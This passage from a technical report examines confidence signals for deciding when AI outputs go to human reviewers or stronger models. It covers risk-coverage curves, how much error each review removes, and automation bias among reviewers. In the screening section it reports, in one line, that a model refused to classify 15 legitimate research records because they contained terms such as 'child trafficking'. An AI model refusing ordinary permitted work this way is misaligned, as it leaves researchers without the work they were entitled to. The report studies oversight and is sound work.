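Some of the agreement reflected an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the four options, gpt-4.1-mini's majority answer kept the same content on only 35% of questions. A system that gives the model a list of labels could shuffle the list between samples, so that a preference for a position shows up as disagreement.

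Agreement did much better in the medical study than in Ding's, probably partly because the tasks differ. The medical agent was right on nine cases in ten, whereas gpt-4.1 was right on about half the science questions. Comparisons between signals also conflict. Token probability beat agreement on short factual answers but lost to it on diagnoses. No signal was clearly best when Ding compared agreement, stated confidence and the true-or-false check on 50 science questions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the choice of measurement can change which signal looks better, even when the answers are the same. A published ranking can therefore help an organisation choose which signals to try, but it can't replace a test on the organisation's own cases.

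A test for doubtful answers must use only information the system will have when it runs. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an AUROC of 0.999 for agreement among ten samples, but the score appears to count how many samples were correct. That count requires the answer key, which a deployed system doesn't have.

### Agreement among different models

Asking several models instead of one should catch mistakes that only one of them makes. Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, accepted a screening decision only when three models from different companies gave the same label. On 471 records that people had screened by consensus, the models agreed on 402, or 85%, and 5 of those decisions were wrong. The models included four irrelevant studies and left out one relevant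 study.

That error rate of 1.2% is probably too low, because the researchers had revised the prompt 22 times using the same 471 records. The next 1,647 records on which the models agreed are a better test. A single reviewer disagreed with 41 of these decisions (2.5%), though the reviewer may have been wrong about some of them. In nearly all of the disagreements, the models had included a study that the reviewer would have excluded, which means extra reading later but no lost studies.

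The method's results varied across six datasets, with the models agreeing on 57% to 85% of records. On the dataset with the weakest results, they agreed on 75 of 132 records and were wrong on about 19% of those. Hilkenmeier and colleagues propose a stop rule for such cases, under which people screen every record if the models' agreed decisions don't match human decisions closely enough on a first labelled sample. They tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

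The 2,043 records outside the first sample cost only about $100 to process. One of the models refused to classify 15 records that contained terms such as "child trafficking". A system should treat a refusal as a disagreement and escalate the case. Checking for full agreement also gives only a yes or no, so operators have no threshold to adjust if reviewers have time for more or fewer cases.

Different models' mistakes are not independent. If they were, three models that were each wrong on 10% of cases would all be wrong on only 0.1%. Ding compared gpt-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions. Both gpt-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were wrong on 15 of them, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 15, about twice as many as chance would produce. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions. Similar training data or flawed questions could explain this. In either case,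 adding models from other companies makes shared mistakes rarer but does not eliminate them.

### A classifier trained on the model's internal activity

At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and uses it to produce the next token. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the hidden state whether the model's answer is right. To build one, an organisation runs the model on cases with known answers, marks each output right or wrong, and stores the hidden state at the last token of the answer. It then fits a simple formula, usually logistic regression, that turns the hidden state into a probability that the answer is right.

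In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) added two steps. Before fitting the probe, they trained the model a little further so that its hidden states would better reflect whether its answers were right. Afterwards, they calibrated the probe's output on separate cases. Once the probe is fitted, scoring an answer takes almost no time.

The researchers tested the method on multiple-choice questions, using models small enough for an organisation to run itself. On a set of general reasoning tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model using the method got 11.3% of questions wrong when it answered all of them. The researchers then deferred the 10% of questions with the lowest scores to a person and counted the remaining wrong answers as a share of all questions.

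| Signal used to choose the 10% | Wrong answers still delivered | Deferred questions the model had wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 11.3% | None deferred |
| Trained probe | 4.9% | About 64% |
| Probability of the whole answer | 7.6% | About 37% |
| Special confidence token, learned in training | 7.9% | About 34% |

Nearly two in three of the answers the probe would have sent for review were wrong, compared with little more than one in three for the other signals. The probe left the fewest wrong answers in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, on medical entrance questions, it was about one point behind the probability of the answer. However, the probe had the advantage of training on over 2,000 labelled questions of the same kind, while the probability of the answer needs no training.

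Alkiek and colleagues also tried to measure the gap between the two most likely options. This signal depends on one token, so it can fail even in multiple choice. They couldn't measure it for 13% of the reasoning answers because their program didn't find the option letter in the text.

A probe can also score a case before the model writes anything, so the system could send cases the model has little chance of getting right straight to a person. Scoring before the answer is less accurate, with an AUROC of 0.63 on medical exam questions, compared with 0.83 after the answer. On the reasoning tasks, where difficulty is easier to judge from the question alone, the figures were 0.81 before and 0.92 after.

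Probes need access to the model's weights, which rules them out for most organisations that rent a model. Their performance also depends on which layer and token they read. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, the AUROC ranged from 0.619 to 0.837 across these choices. Alkiek and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes transferred poorly from one dataset to another, so a new type of email would probably require new labelled examples.

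### Fixed rules

A rule escalates a case based on a fact about it, regardless of how confident the model is. The email company might escalate every refund above $5,000 and every complaint without an order number. These rules only compare an amount with a limit or check for an empty field, so they take very little computation and are easy to explain to an auditor.

A missing order number is a reason to doubt the label, because the model may have filled the gap with a guess. A large amount doesn't make the label less likely to be right, but it makes a mistake more expensive. A confidence signal can't replace the rule about large amounts, since the model's confidence can be the same for a $20 refund and a $20,000 one.

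Rules catch only the problems that someone foresaw, and they can't rank the cases they catch. If a third of all emails lack an order number, a rule that escalates such emails sends that whole third to reviewers, including the many that the model handles well. The company can use its log of what triggered each escalation to find the rules that mostly escalate correct answers.

### Long answers and work in several steps

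Token probabilities are harder to use for a two-page reply to a customer than for a label, which only a few tokens determine. Most tokens in the reply are easy to predict, so one wrong date barely changes the average probability, and the product of all the probabilities mostly reflects length. One remedy is to split the reply into separate claims, score each one, and escalate the reply if any claim scores too low.

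For an agent that works in several steps, multiplying the confidence at each step can give the wrong overall confidence, because the steps depend on each other. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that must succeed at two steps, each with a 50% chance of success. Multiplying gives 25%. But if both steps succeed whenever the same coin toss lands heads, the true chance is 50%, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. The confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases. Multiplication is even less accurate for agents that can retry a failed step.

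*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) describes other ways to combine the steps, such as averaging their scores or using only the least confident step or the last one. How the steps are combined can matter more than which measure of doubt is used. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested five models on four sets of tasks in which an agent uses software tools, for example to handle a customer's request. For one model on telecom tasks, averaging token probabilities over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.725. Using only the first turn gave 0.228, so failed runs usually scored higher than successful ones. Of 240 combinations of model, task set and scoring method based on token probability, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5.

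Asking the model to judge the finished run was more dependable and needed only one extra call, although it did badly on airline tasks for some models. Agreement among repeated runs was often the best signal. To measure it, Bouchard and Chauhan compared which tools the agent used in each run, or had another model judge whether two runs reached the same result. Agreement can be a poor signal when the agent usually fails. On one set of tasks with a success rate of 11%, the measure that used a judge model had an AUROC of 0.342, probably because most runs failed in the same way and were counted as agreeing.

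Repeating a run is also harder than repeating an answer. An agent that issues refunds can't issue the same refund four times to see whether the runs agree, so the extra runs need a test copy of the company's systems. Even with one, all the scores in Bouchard and Chauhan's study come from completed runs, so they can help decide whether a person should check the result but are too late to stop a harmful action during the run.

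Scores available during a run are still weak. Lin and colleagues checked the stated confidence of four models at several points in runs of up to 50 steps. The models' confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps. Pooling all the checkpoints also hid overconfidence late in the runs, so calibration needs a separate check at each stage. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) combines many signals from the whole run, because methods made for single answers miss errors that build up over several steps.

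A single score also can't show whether the agent is unsure because the customer's request is ambiguous or because it lacks a fact, as Lin and colleagues point out. The agent should ask the customer what an ambiguous request means, but it can look up a missing fact or pass the case to a reviewer. If it escalates on a low score alone, it will send reviewers some questions that only the customer can answer.

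## Measuring how much error each review removes

The email company can review messages in order of confidence, starting with the lowest, and stop at any point. The reviewer finds many wrong labels at first and fewer later, and eventually makes more mistakes than the model would have. To choose when to stop, the company needs to know how quickly the number of errors removed per review falls.

### The risk–coverage curve

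A risk–coverage curve shows how the accepted error rate changes with coverage. To draw one, the company sorts a set of labelled messages by confidence and starts with a threshold so high that it accepts none of them. It then lowers the threshold past one message at a time, and at each step plots the error rate among the accepted messages against the share of all messages accepted.

El-Yaniv and Wiener named this trade-off, but *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) credits Chow's 1970 paper with the underlying point that an error rate means little without the corresponding coverage. The same email model has an accepted error rate of 2.0% at 50% coverage and 7.4% at 85% coverage.

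*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) recommends using the risk-coverage curve to choose a threshold because coverage determines how much review an organisation has to pay for. The ROC curve, whose area is the AUROC, doesn't show coverage.

The accepted error rate usually rises with coverage, but not necessarily at every step. If the model's most confident answer is wrong, the curve starts at 100% and falls as correct answers join the accepted set. The low-coverage end of any curve includes few cases, so the error rate there can be very low or very high by chance.

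### Errors removed per extra review

The curve doesn't show what happens to the escalated messages. The next table adds those outcomes, using the reviewer from the running example, who is right 95% of the time.

| Messages reviewed | Accepted error rate | Errors accepted | Errors after review | All errors | Errors removed per extra review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 1,380 | 0 | 1,380 | |
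| Lowest 15% | 7.4% | 630 | 75 | 705 | 0.45 |
| Lowest 30% | 4.3% | 300 | 150 | 450 | 0.17 |
| Lowest 50% | 2.0% | 100 | 250 | 350 | 0.05 |
| All | None accepted | 0 | 500 | 500 | −0.03 |

Each figure in the last column is the model's error rate on the extra messages minus the reviewer's. In the lowest band, the model gets 50% of labels wrong and the reviewer gets 5% wrong, so 100 reviews remove 45 errors. In the top band, the model gets 2% wrong, so 100 reviews add 3 errors, which is why reviewing everything is worse than reviewing half.

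The company could miss this turning point if it looked only at the accepted error rate, which never gets worse in this example as the company reviews more. The average number of errors removed per review can also mislead it. Reviewing the lowest 50% removes 1,030 errors, or 0.21 per review, but the last 2,000 of those reviews remove only 100 errors, or 0.05 per review. At that rate, removing one more error takes 20 reviews, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an error and a review each cost.

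### The random-review baseline

Even a reviewer who picks messages at random will find errors, so only part of the benefit comes from the signal. If the company reviewed a random 30% of messages, the model would have mislabelled 966 of the 7,000 left unreviewed, and the reviewer would leave another 150 wrong, for a total of 1,116. Random review therefore removes 264 errors, or 0.09 per review. Reviewing the 30% with the lowest confidence removes 930, or 0.31 per review, so the signal accounts for the additional 666.

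On a risk–coverage plot, random review gives a flat line at the model's overall error rate, because the accepted messages are a random sample of all messages. Some researchers instead plot the remaining errors as a share of all cases and assume that reviewers fix every error they see. Random review then gives a straight line that falls to zero. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) compares signals using the prediction–rejection ratio, which is the area between this line and the signal's curve divided by the area between this line and a perfect signal's curve. The ratio is 1 for a perfect signal, 0 for a random one and negative for one worse than random. The email signal scores 0.68. When answers are either right or wrong, the ratio equals 2 × AUROC − 1.

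A confidence signal can add little to random review when its threshold is badly set. In *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) trained an image classifier to recognise six kinds of surface defect in steel, and used a language model only to write up the results. The classifier got 268 of 270 test images right. The system sent an image to a person if the classifier's confidence was below 0.90 or its top two classes were nearly tied. This rule selected 237 images (87.78%), including both errors. Reviewing 237 images at random would have caught 1.76 errors on average, so at this threshold the signal caught only about a quarter of an error more than random selection.

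Both errors were among the 14 images with confidence below 0.60, so reviewing only those 14 could have caught them. The classifier was right on all of the next 223 images, where its confidence averaged about 80%. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya chose 0.90 to be cautious and did not search for the best threshold. A threshold of 0.60 looks better only in hindsight, and two errors are far too few to base a threshold on. The classifier was also right on all 33 accepted images, but 33 images are too few to show that accepting them is safe, since the true accuracy at that confidence could be as low as 89%.

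### What the area under the curve hides

Researchers often summarize a risk–coverage curve by the area under it, or AURC. This is the error rate among accepted labels, averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The email signal has an AURC of 4.2% if messages within each band are ordered randomly. Ordering all messages randomly gives 13.8%, the model's overall error rate. A perfect signal, which puts all 1,380 wrong labels last, gives 1.0% rather than zero because the system has to accept some wrong labels at the highest levels of coverage.

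As with the AUROC, a better area doesn't guarantee fewer errors at the one threshold a company will use. Suppose a second signal sorts the same messages differently:

| Messages, from highest confidence to lowest | Errors, first signal | Errors, second signal |
|---|---|---|
| First 5,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Next 2,000 | 200 | 400 |
| Next 1,500 | 330 | 460 |
| Last 1,500 | 750 | 500 |
| Area under the curve | 4.2% | 4.0% |
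| Errors accepted at 70% coverage | 300 | 420 |

The second signal has the better area under the curve, but it lets through 120 more errors than the first if the company has enough staff to review 30% of messages.

The area favours the second signal because it gives a lot of weight to errors at the top of the list, as *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) explains. Such an error stays in the accepted set at almost every level of coverage, and at low coverage it is one of very few accepted cases, so it raises the error rate a lot. Among 10,000 messages, an error in 100th place adds about 6.6 times as much to the area as one in 5,000th place.

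Traub and colleagues propose plotting accepted errors as a share of all cases instead of accepted cases. In the area under that curve, the error in 100th place counts only about twice as much. The first email signal then scores 2.9% and the second 3.2%, which reverses their order. When the researchers compared 13 confidence signals on six datasets, switching to this measure changed the ranking on five of the datasets.

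When two signals' error curves cross, the area under each curve is not enough to choose between them, because the better signal depends on how many cases are reviewed. In *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026), one signal had the lowest error at 50% to 60% coverage but not near full coverage. It could suit an organisation that reviews half its cases but not one that reviews one in twenty.

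Results at specific points on the curve are more useful, though the choice of point can make the same improvement look small or very large. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* compared two confidence measures: average token probability and the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true. For a 7-billion-parameter model on school science questions, switching from the first to the second cut the error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1% and raised the coverage achievable at a 10% error rate from 0.9% to 46.3%. An organisation that could tolerate 10% errors would go from reviewing almost everything to reviewing about half. On questions designed around common misconceptions, the same switch cut the error rate at 80% coverage only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and the total probability of the answer did better than both measures, at 37.5%.

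An organisation with several kinds of case also needs a curve for the mixture it receives. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested eight models on writing commands for other programs. Average token uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.74 on each of two tasks but 0.71 on the two combined. That drop is smaller than the margin of error, but there is a sound reason to expect one. A single threshold compares cases across tasks, so a wrong answer on one task can appear more certain than a right answer on the other, even if the signal ranks well within each. Ranking quality therefore has to be measured on the mixture itself, unlike accuracy, which is the weighted average of the accuracies on the mixture's parts.

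### How much deferral has helped

Deferral worked well in *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that classifies scientific peer reviews as human-written, human-written but polished by a language model, or fully model-written. The system compares a review's claims with those in AI-written reviews of the same paper, then feeds these comparisons and statistics about the wording to a classifier made of decision trees. The researchers trained and tested it on more than 20,000 reviews of 800 papers. Its average confidence was 0.91 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong. When it deferred reviews with confidence below 0.80, it classified the remaining 79% automatically, and 94.7% of those classifications were right.

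Duarte and colleagues' results for each class imply that the system would have misclassified about 12% of reviews without any deferral. On that estimate, it was wrong on nearly 40% of the reviews it flagged, about three times its overall error rate. If people classified every flagged review correctly, about 4% of all reviews would still be wrong, compared with about 10% if they correctly classified the same number chosen at random.

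That assumption is hard to defend here, because the person who receives a flagged review also has to guess who wrote it. The curve may not carry over to new models either. The share of AI-written reviews that the system recognised fell from 91% to 67% when the reviews came from models absent from the training data.

*Large-scale deep learning for metastasis detection in pathology reports*, by Krawczuk, Fox and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and several cancer registries, reports another large gain. The researchers trained a specialised neural network on 60,471 reports to detect whether a patient's cancer had spread. Deferring the least confident predictions left 72.9% of reports with the model and raised recall, the share of reports in a category that the model correctly assigns to it, from 0.894 to 0.969.

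The higher recall covers only the reports the model kept. The model deferred 48% of the reports that showed metastasis but 18% of those that didn't, so staff would have to read nearly half of the reports the registries most want to find. The whole system's recall also depends on how well staff read the deferred reports. Llama 3, the general language model used for comparison, had no deferral step, so its recall of 0.824 doesn't show how well a language model would choose cases for review.

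Deferral helped much less with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, Socrates, Wright and colleagues (2025) asked it which medicines 92 older emergency patients might be better off stopping, out of the 626 they took in total. For each medicine, the model had to find a relevant guideline and then decide whether it applied to the patient.

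The researchers sampled each answer five times and weighted the votes by the model's stated confidence. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's positive findings that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. As the system deferred more cases, the F1 score on the remaining cases ranged only from 0.85 to 0.88 for finding guidelines and from 0.62 to 0.73 for recommendations.

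Socrates and colleagues attribute the small gains to poor calibration, since the model's confidence in a recommendation never fell below about 54%. But the more direct problem is poor ranking, because too many wrong recommendations scored as high as right ones. Missing information and other ambiguities in the record accounted for 39.3% of the errors, and a reviewer with only the same record might be unable to resolve those either.

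A reviewer can therefore find an error without removing it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, using 720 answers, half of them wrong by design, and a budget of 144 reviews. They ranked one queue by how likely each answer was to be wrong. For the other, they also took into account how easily someone could correct each error and how serious it was. With either queue, almost all the reviews went to wrong answers, and about 60% of the wrong answers were left unreviewed, the lowest share possible with 144 reviews, compared with 80% under random review.

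About 43 errors in the first queue had a clear correction in the evidence, compared with about 102 in the second. That amounts to 0.30 and 0.71 corrected errors per review, although both queues were equally good at finding errors. The second queue had the higher correction rate because it concentrated on wrong numbers. In one detailed run, it included none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding, and overall it left more serious errors unreviewed. Park and colleagues set how easy each type of error was to correct and simulated the corrections with fixed rules, so real reviewers might fix more or fewer.

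### When a stronger model can take the case

A system can also pass doubtful cases to a stronger model. As with a human reviewer, this helps if the stronger model makes fewer errors on those cases than the first model would have made.

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents doing household tasks in a text simulation. A smaller model chose each action unless its token probabilities indicated too much doubt, in which case a larger model chose instead. Qwen3-80B alone completed 68.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 alone completed 78.3%. Together they completed 80.8%, and the difference from GPT-5.2 alone was within the margin of error. Across the experiments, deferring about 15% of decisions was enough to match the larger model.

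Random deferral did nearly as well, at 77.0%, so about 70% of the improvement over the smaller model came from having GPT-5.2 take some of the steps, regardless of which ones. One good action may be enough to get an agent out of a loop, so the choice of step could matter less here than in the email system, where each review affects only one message.

A second model is much less useful if it fails on the same cases as the first. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Wayfair, an online furniture retailer that uses a language model to judge whether a photo can be a product's main image. The photo must meet all 11 rules. The direct and reasoning models are both Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, with extended reasoning switched off for the direct model and on for the reasoning model.

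The router is a small separate network that estimates each version's chance of being right and the chance that both are wrong. It sends an image to a person if both versions seem likely to be wrong or neither seems likely enough to be right. Otherwise, it uses the reasoning version only when the expected gain in accuracy justifies the extra computation. It sent 305 of the 1,405 test images to people.

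| Where the router sent the image | Images | Direct version right | Reasoning version right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct version | 570 | 76.7% | 78.6% | 12.8% |
| Reasoning version | 530 | 75.1% | 79.6% | 12.5% |
| Person | 305 | 39.7% | 33.8% | 50.8% |

On the 530 images that the router sent to the reasoning version, reasoning removed about 24 errors that the direct version would have made. In these cases, more computation can take a person's place. On the 305 images sent to people, reasoning made the results worse. Even a system that always picked the better of the two versions' answers would have been wrong on half of them.

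The shared failures came from rules that require judgement. Both versions were wrong about whether the product was the main focus in 17.4% of images, and about whether enough of its front was visible in 16.7%. They never failed together on the six objective rules, such as the ones against added text or visible people. More reasoning can help a model check a fact, but it can't determine what the company counts as "main focus". A different and more capable model might share fewer of these errors. Where a rule is unclear, rewriting it could help more than a better model or more review.

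With the router, 82.8% of decisions were right after people reviewed 21.7% of the images. The same two versions reached 69.5% without human review, and reviewing the same share at random would have raised this to about 76%. A simpler method that chose cases by the models' stated confidence reached 82.0% with 20.0% reviewed. That difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. The router had a clearer advantage in computation, saving 66.2% of the reasoning tokens compared with 55.2% for the simpler method. Both methods' accuracy figures include the reviewed images. Among the images that nobody checked, the router's decisions were right about 78% of the time.

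### The reviewer missing from most curves

Lyu and colleagues count every reviewed image as correct, and most studies of this kind either do the same or leave reviewed cases out. This assumption is least convincing where the system relies on people most, because the images sent to reviewers often involve subjective rules, and the paper acknowledges that human labels can be inconsistent on such rules. If reviewers were right on 95% of the images sent to them, overall accuracy would fall from 82.8% to 81.7%.

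A small reviewer error rate matters more when the model is already accurate. In the steel study, 237 image reviews caught two errors. If inspectors misclassified 1% of those images, they would add about as many errors as they removed.

The same assumption makes some common measures of success overstate the benefit of deferral. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) measures that benefit as the percentage fall in errors the system accepts. For the email system at a threshold of 0.85, accepted errors fall from 1,380 to 300, a reduction of 78%, but the real reduction is 67% once the reviewer's 150 errors are added. If the company reviewed every message, the measured reduction would be 100% and the real one 64%.

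An organisation needs to record what happens to each escalated case to draw a curve that includes the reviewer. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, suggests recording four outcomes: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts a machine error, changes a correct output unnecessarily, or passes on a case that remains ambiguous. The email reviewer's 150 errors could be wrong labels the reviewer approved or correct labels the reviewer changed. The two problems need different remedies, and an organisation can't distinguish them from the reviewer's success rate alone.

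## What reviewers catch and what their time costs

Most of the email system figures so far are for a reviewer who is right on 95% of messages at every confidence level. The less reliable reviewer mentioned earlier is right on only 80% of messages with confidence below 0.70. If that reviewer checks the 30% of messages with the lowest confidence, 675 errors remain instead of 450.

| Messages reviewed | All errors, reviewer 95% right everywhere | All errors, reviewer 80% right below 0.70 |
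|---|---|---|
| None | 1,380 | 1,380 |
| Lowest 15% | 705 | 930 |
| Lowest 30% | 450 | 675 |
| Lowest 50% | 350 | 575 |
| All | 500 | 725 |

Once review starts, the difference stays at 225 errors, because all the extra errors are among the 1,500 messages that the system escalates first. Reviewing more messages doesn't remove these errors, so the company would have to improve how reviewers handle the hardest messages.

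### Measuring success on escalated cases

Testing the same reviewer on a random sample of all 10,000 messages would hide this problem. The reviewer would be right on about 93% of that sample, but is right on only 87.5% of the 3,000 messages that the system escalates. A company that relied on the 93% figure would expect about 518 errors at a threshold of 0.85.

The success rate can be lower on escalated messages even if people find them no harder than the rest, because the model is wrong more often on them. Suppose a reviewer corrects 70% of the model's wrong labels and changes 2.7% of its right labels to wrong ones. The model is wrong on 36% of escalated messages, so the success rate there is 0.36 × 70% + 0.64 × 97.3%, or 87.5%. Across all messages the model is wrong on only 13.8%, and the same reviewer would have a success rate of 93.5%. A reviewer can therefore have a high overall success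 rate while missing 30% of the model's errors.

The company can measure how often reviewers fix wrong labels, and how often they change right ones to wrong ones, by drawing a random sample of escalated messages that have been reviewed. A second person labels each message without seeing the earlier answers, and an expert settles the disagreements. With 200 messages, a measured success rate of 87.5% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so estimating the rate separately for each confidence band would take a larger sample.

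Such checks can take much longer than the reviews they measure. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied Los Angeles debt cases in which the court had ruled for the debt collector by default. To find out what the court had missed, three law students independently checked each of 188 cases against detailed guidelines, and the majority answer counted as correct. Each check took 14.1 minutes on average, so a case took about 42 minutes of the students' time, compared with about four minutes for the court's own attorneys.

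### When correcting takes more effort than agreeing

A reviewer can often confirm a model's answer with one click, but correcting it takes more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of this extra work in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people from an online work platform. Each participant looked at ten tables from company reports and judged whether an AI had extracted the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and the other half only had to mark it as wrong.

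Participants who had to enter a figure missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but that difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and the time they spent. Having to enter a figure therefore changed the kind of mistake more than the number, which matters if a missed error does more harm than a needless correction.

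Both accuracy figures are low. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong, so a participant who rejected all seven would have scored 57%. Participants also got credit for noticing an error even if they did not supply the right figure.

One possible remedy is to make agreeing take as much effort as correcting, for example by having the email reviewer pick a label from the full list every time. Beck and colleagues did not test this. They tested a bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants, which made no meaningful difference. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start, rather than three right ones, did not make people more careful later either.

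In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did find a modest effect of early errors. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. People who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, and people who had seen five bid 21 cents, about a fifth less.

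Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than any of Beck and colleagues' experimental changes did. Those who had been more sceptical in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. This correlation doesn't show that teaching reviewers to be sceptical would help.

Participants also caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of errors that resembled typing mistakes and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke a rule about which emissions to count. A reviewer can spot a wrong digit by comparing two numbers, but has to understand the rules to see that one has been broken. The wrong labels that reach the email reviewer are probably more like the rule errors, since the model had low confidence in its classification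 of those messages.

### Professionals given wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated suggestions too readily, also affects trained professionals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions.

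The physicians who received flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received correct ones, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. The correct suggestions probably raised the comparison group's scores, so the harm compared with no advice may be smaller than 14 points.

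Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Wrong suggestions later reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites another experiment, in which physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

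*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found a milder effect in a randomised trial of an image model for lung pathology. Pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the model's answer in only 0.6% of 5,264 observations. But the model was wrong in just 120 of the 5,264, so it had few chances to mislead anyone. Twelve observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer, or about one for every ten wrong answers shown. A fallback gives its reviewers many more chances to be misled, because it selects the cases the model is likely to get wrong.

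Laboratory experiments may also exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the bias was weaker or absent when experts did realistic tasks from their own work. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. An organisation can't assume that its own reviewers will miss as many errors as the radiologists did, or that expertise will prevent the bias.

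### Hiding the answer, deciding first and showing sources

The most direct remedy is to hide the model's answer, but this also removes any help it could have given. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 106 experiments in which people with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Hiding the answer makes most sense where the reviewer is much more reliable than the model, as in the email system's lowest band.

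As a compromise, reviewers can record their own answer before they see the model's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used this order with 46 physicians in dermatology, who each answered 16 questions. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% once they saw the model's answer and its sources. The physicians corrected 110 of their own wrong answers but also gave up 23 right ones. When they were right and the model was wrong, they still gave up their answer in 17 of 48 cases, despite having decided first. The study had no group that saw the model's answer from the start, so it can't show whether the order helped.

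The order had a different effect in Dong, Lin and Lee's *EduPanel* (2026). Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos, then saw an AI's ratings, including 26 that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct ratings. They revised their own rating only about a fifth of the time, whether the AI was right or wrong, which limited the damage from bad advice but also meant that good advice had little influence.

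If the email reviewer corrected 44% of wrong labels and changed 10% of right ones to wrong ones, 797 of the 3,000 escalated messages would end up with the wrong label. About 73% would be labeled correctly, not far above the 64% if someone approved every label unread.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results on whether deciding first works. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that it reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did in simple, one-off decisions. But three interventions designed to make people think before accepting the AI's advice failed in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Deciding first also takes extra time on every case, including the many where the model is right, so an organisation should test it on its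 own cases before making it compulsory.

Explanations help mainly when they make checking an answer easier than solving the problem from scratch, according to five experiments with 731 participants that *AI Watchdog* cites. An explanation that only makes an answer sound reasonable can lead people to accept more wrong answers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display that people used to check the work of web-browsing and other agents. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

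The sources a model cites can also help or mislead people. Chanda and colleagues' physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the model's citations seemed to support its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the second group of questions may have been harder. By contrast, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the model listed its sources.

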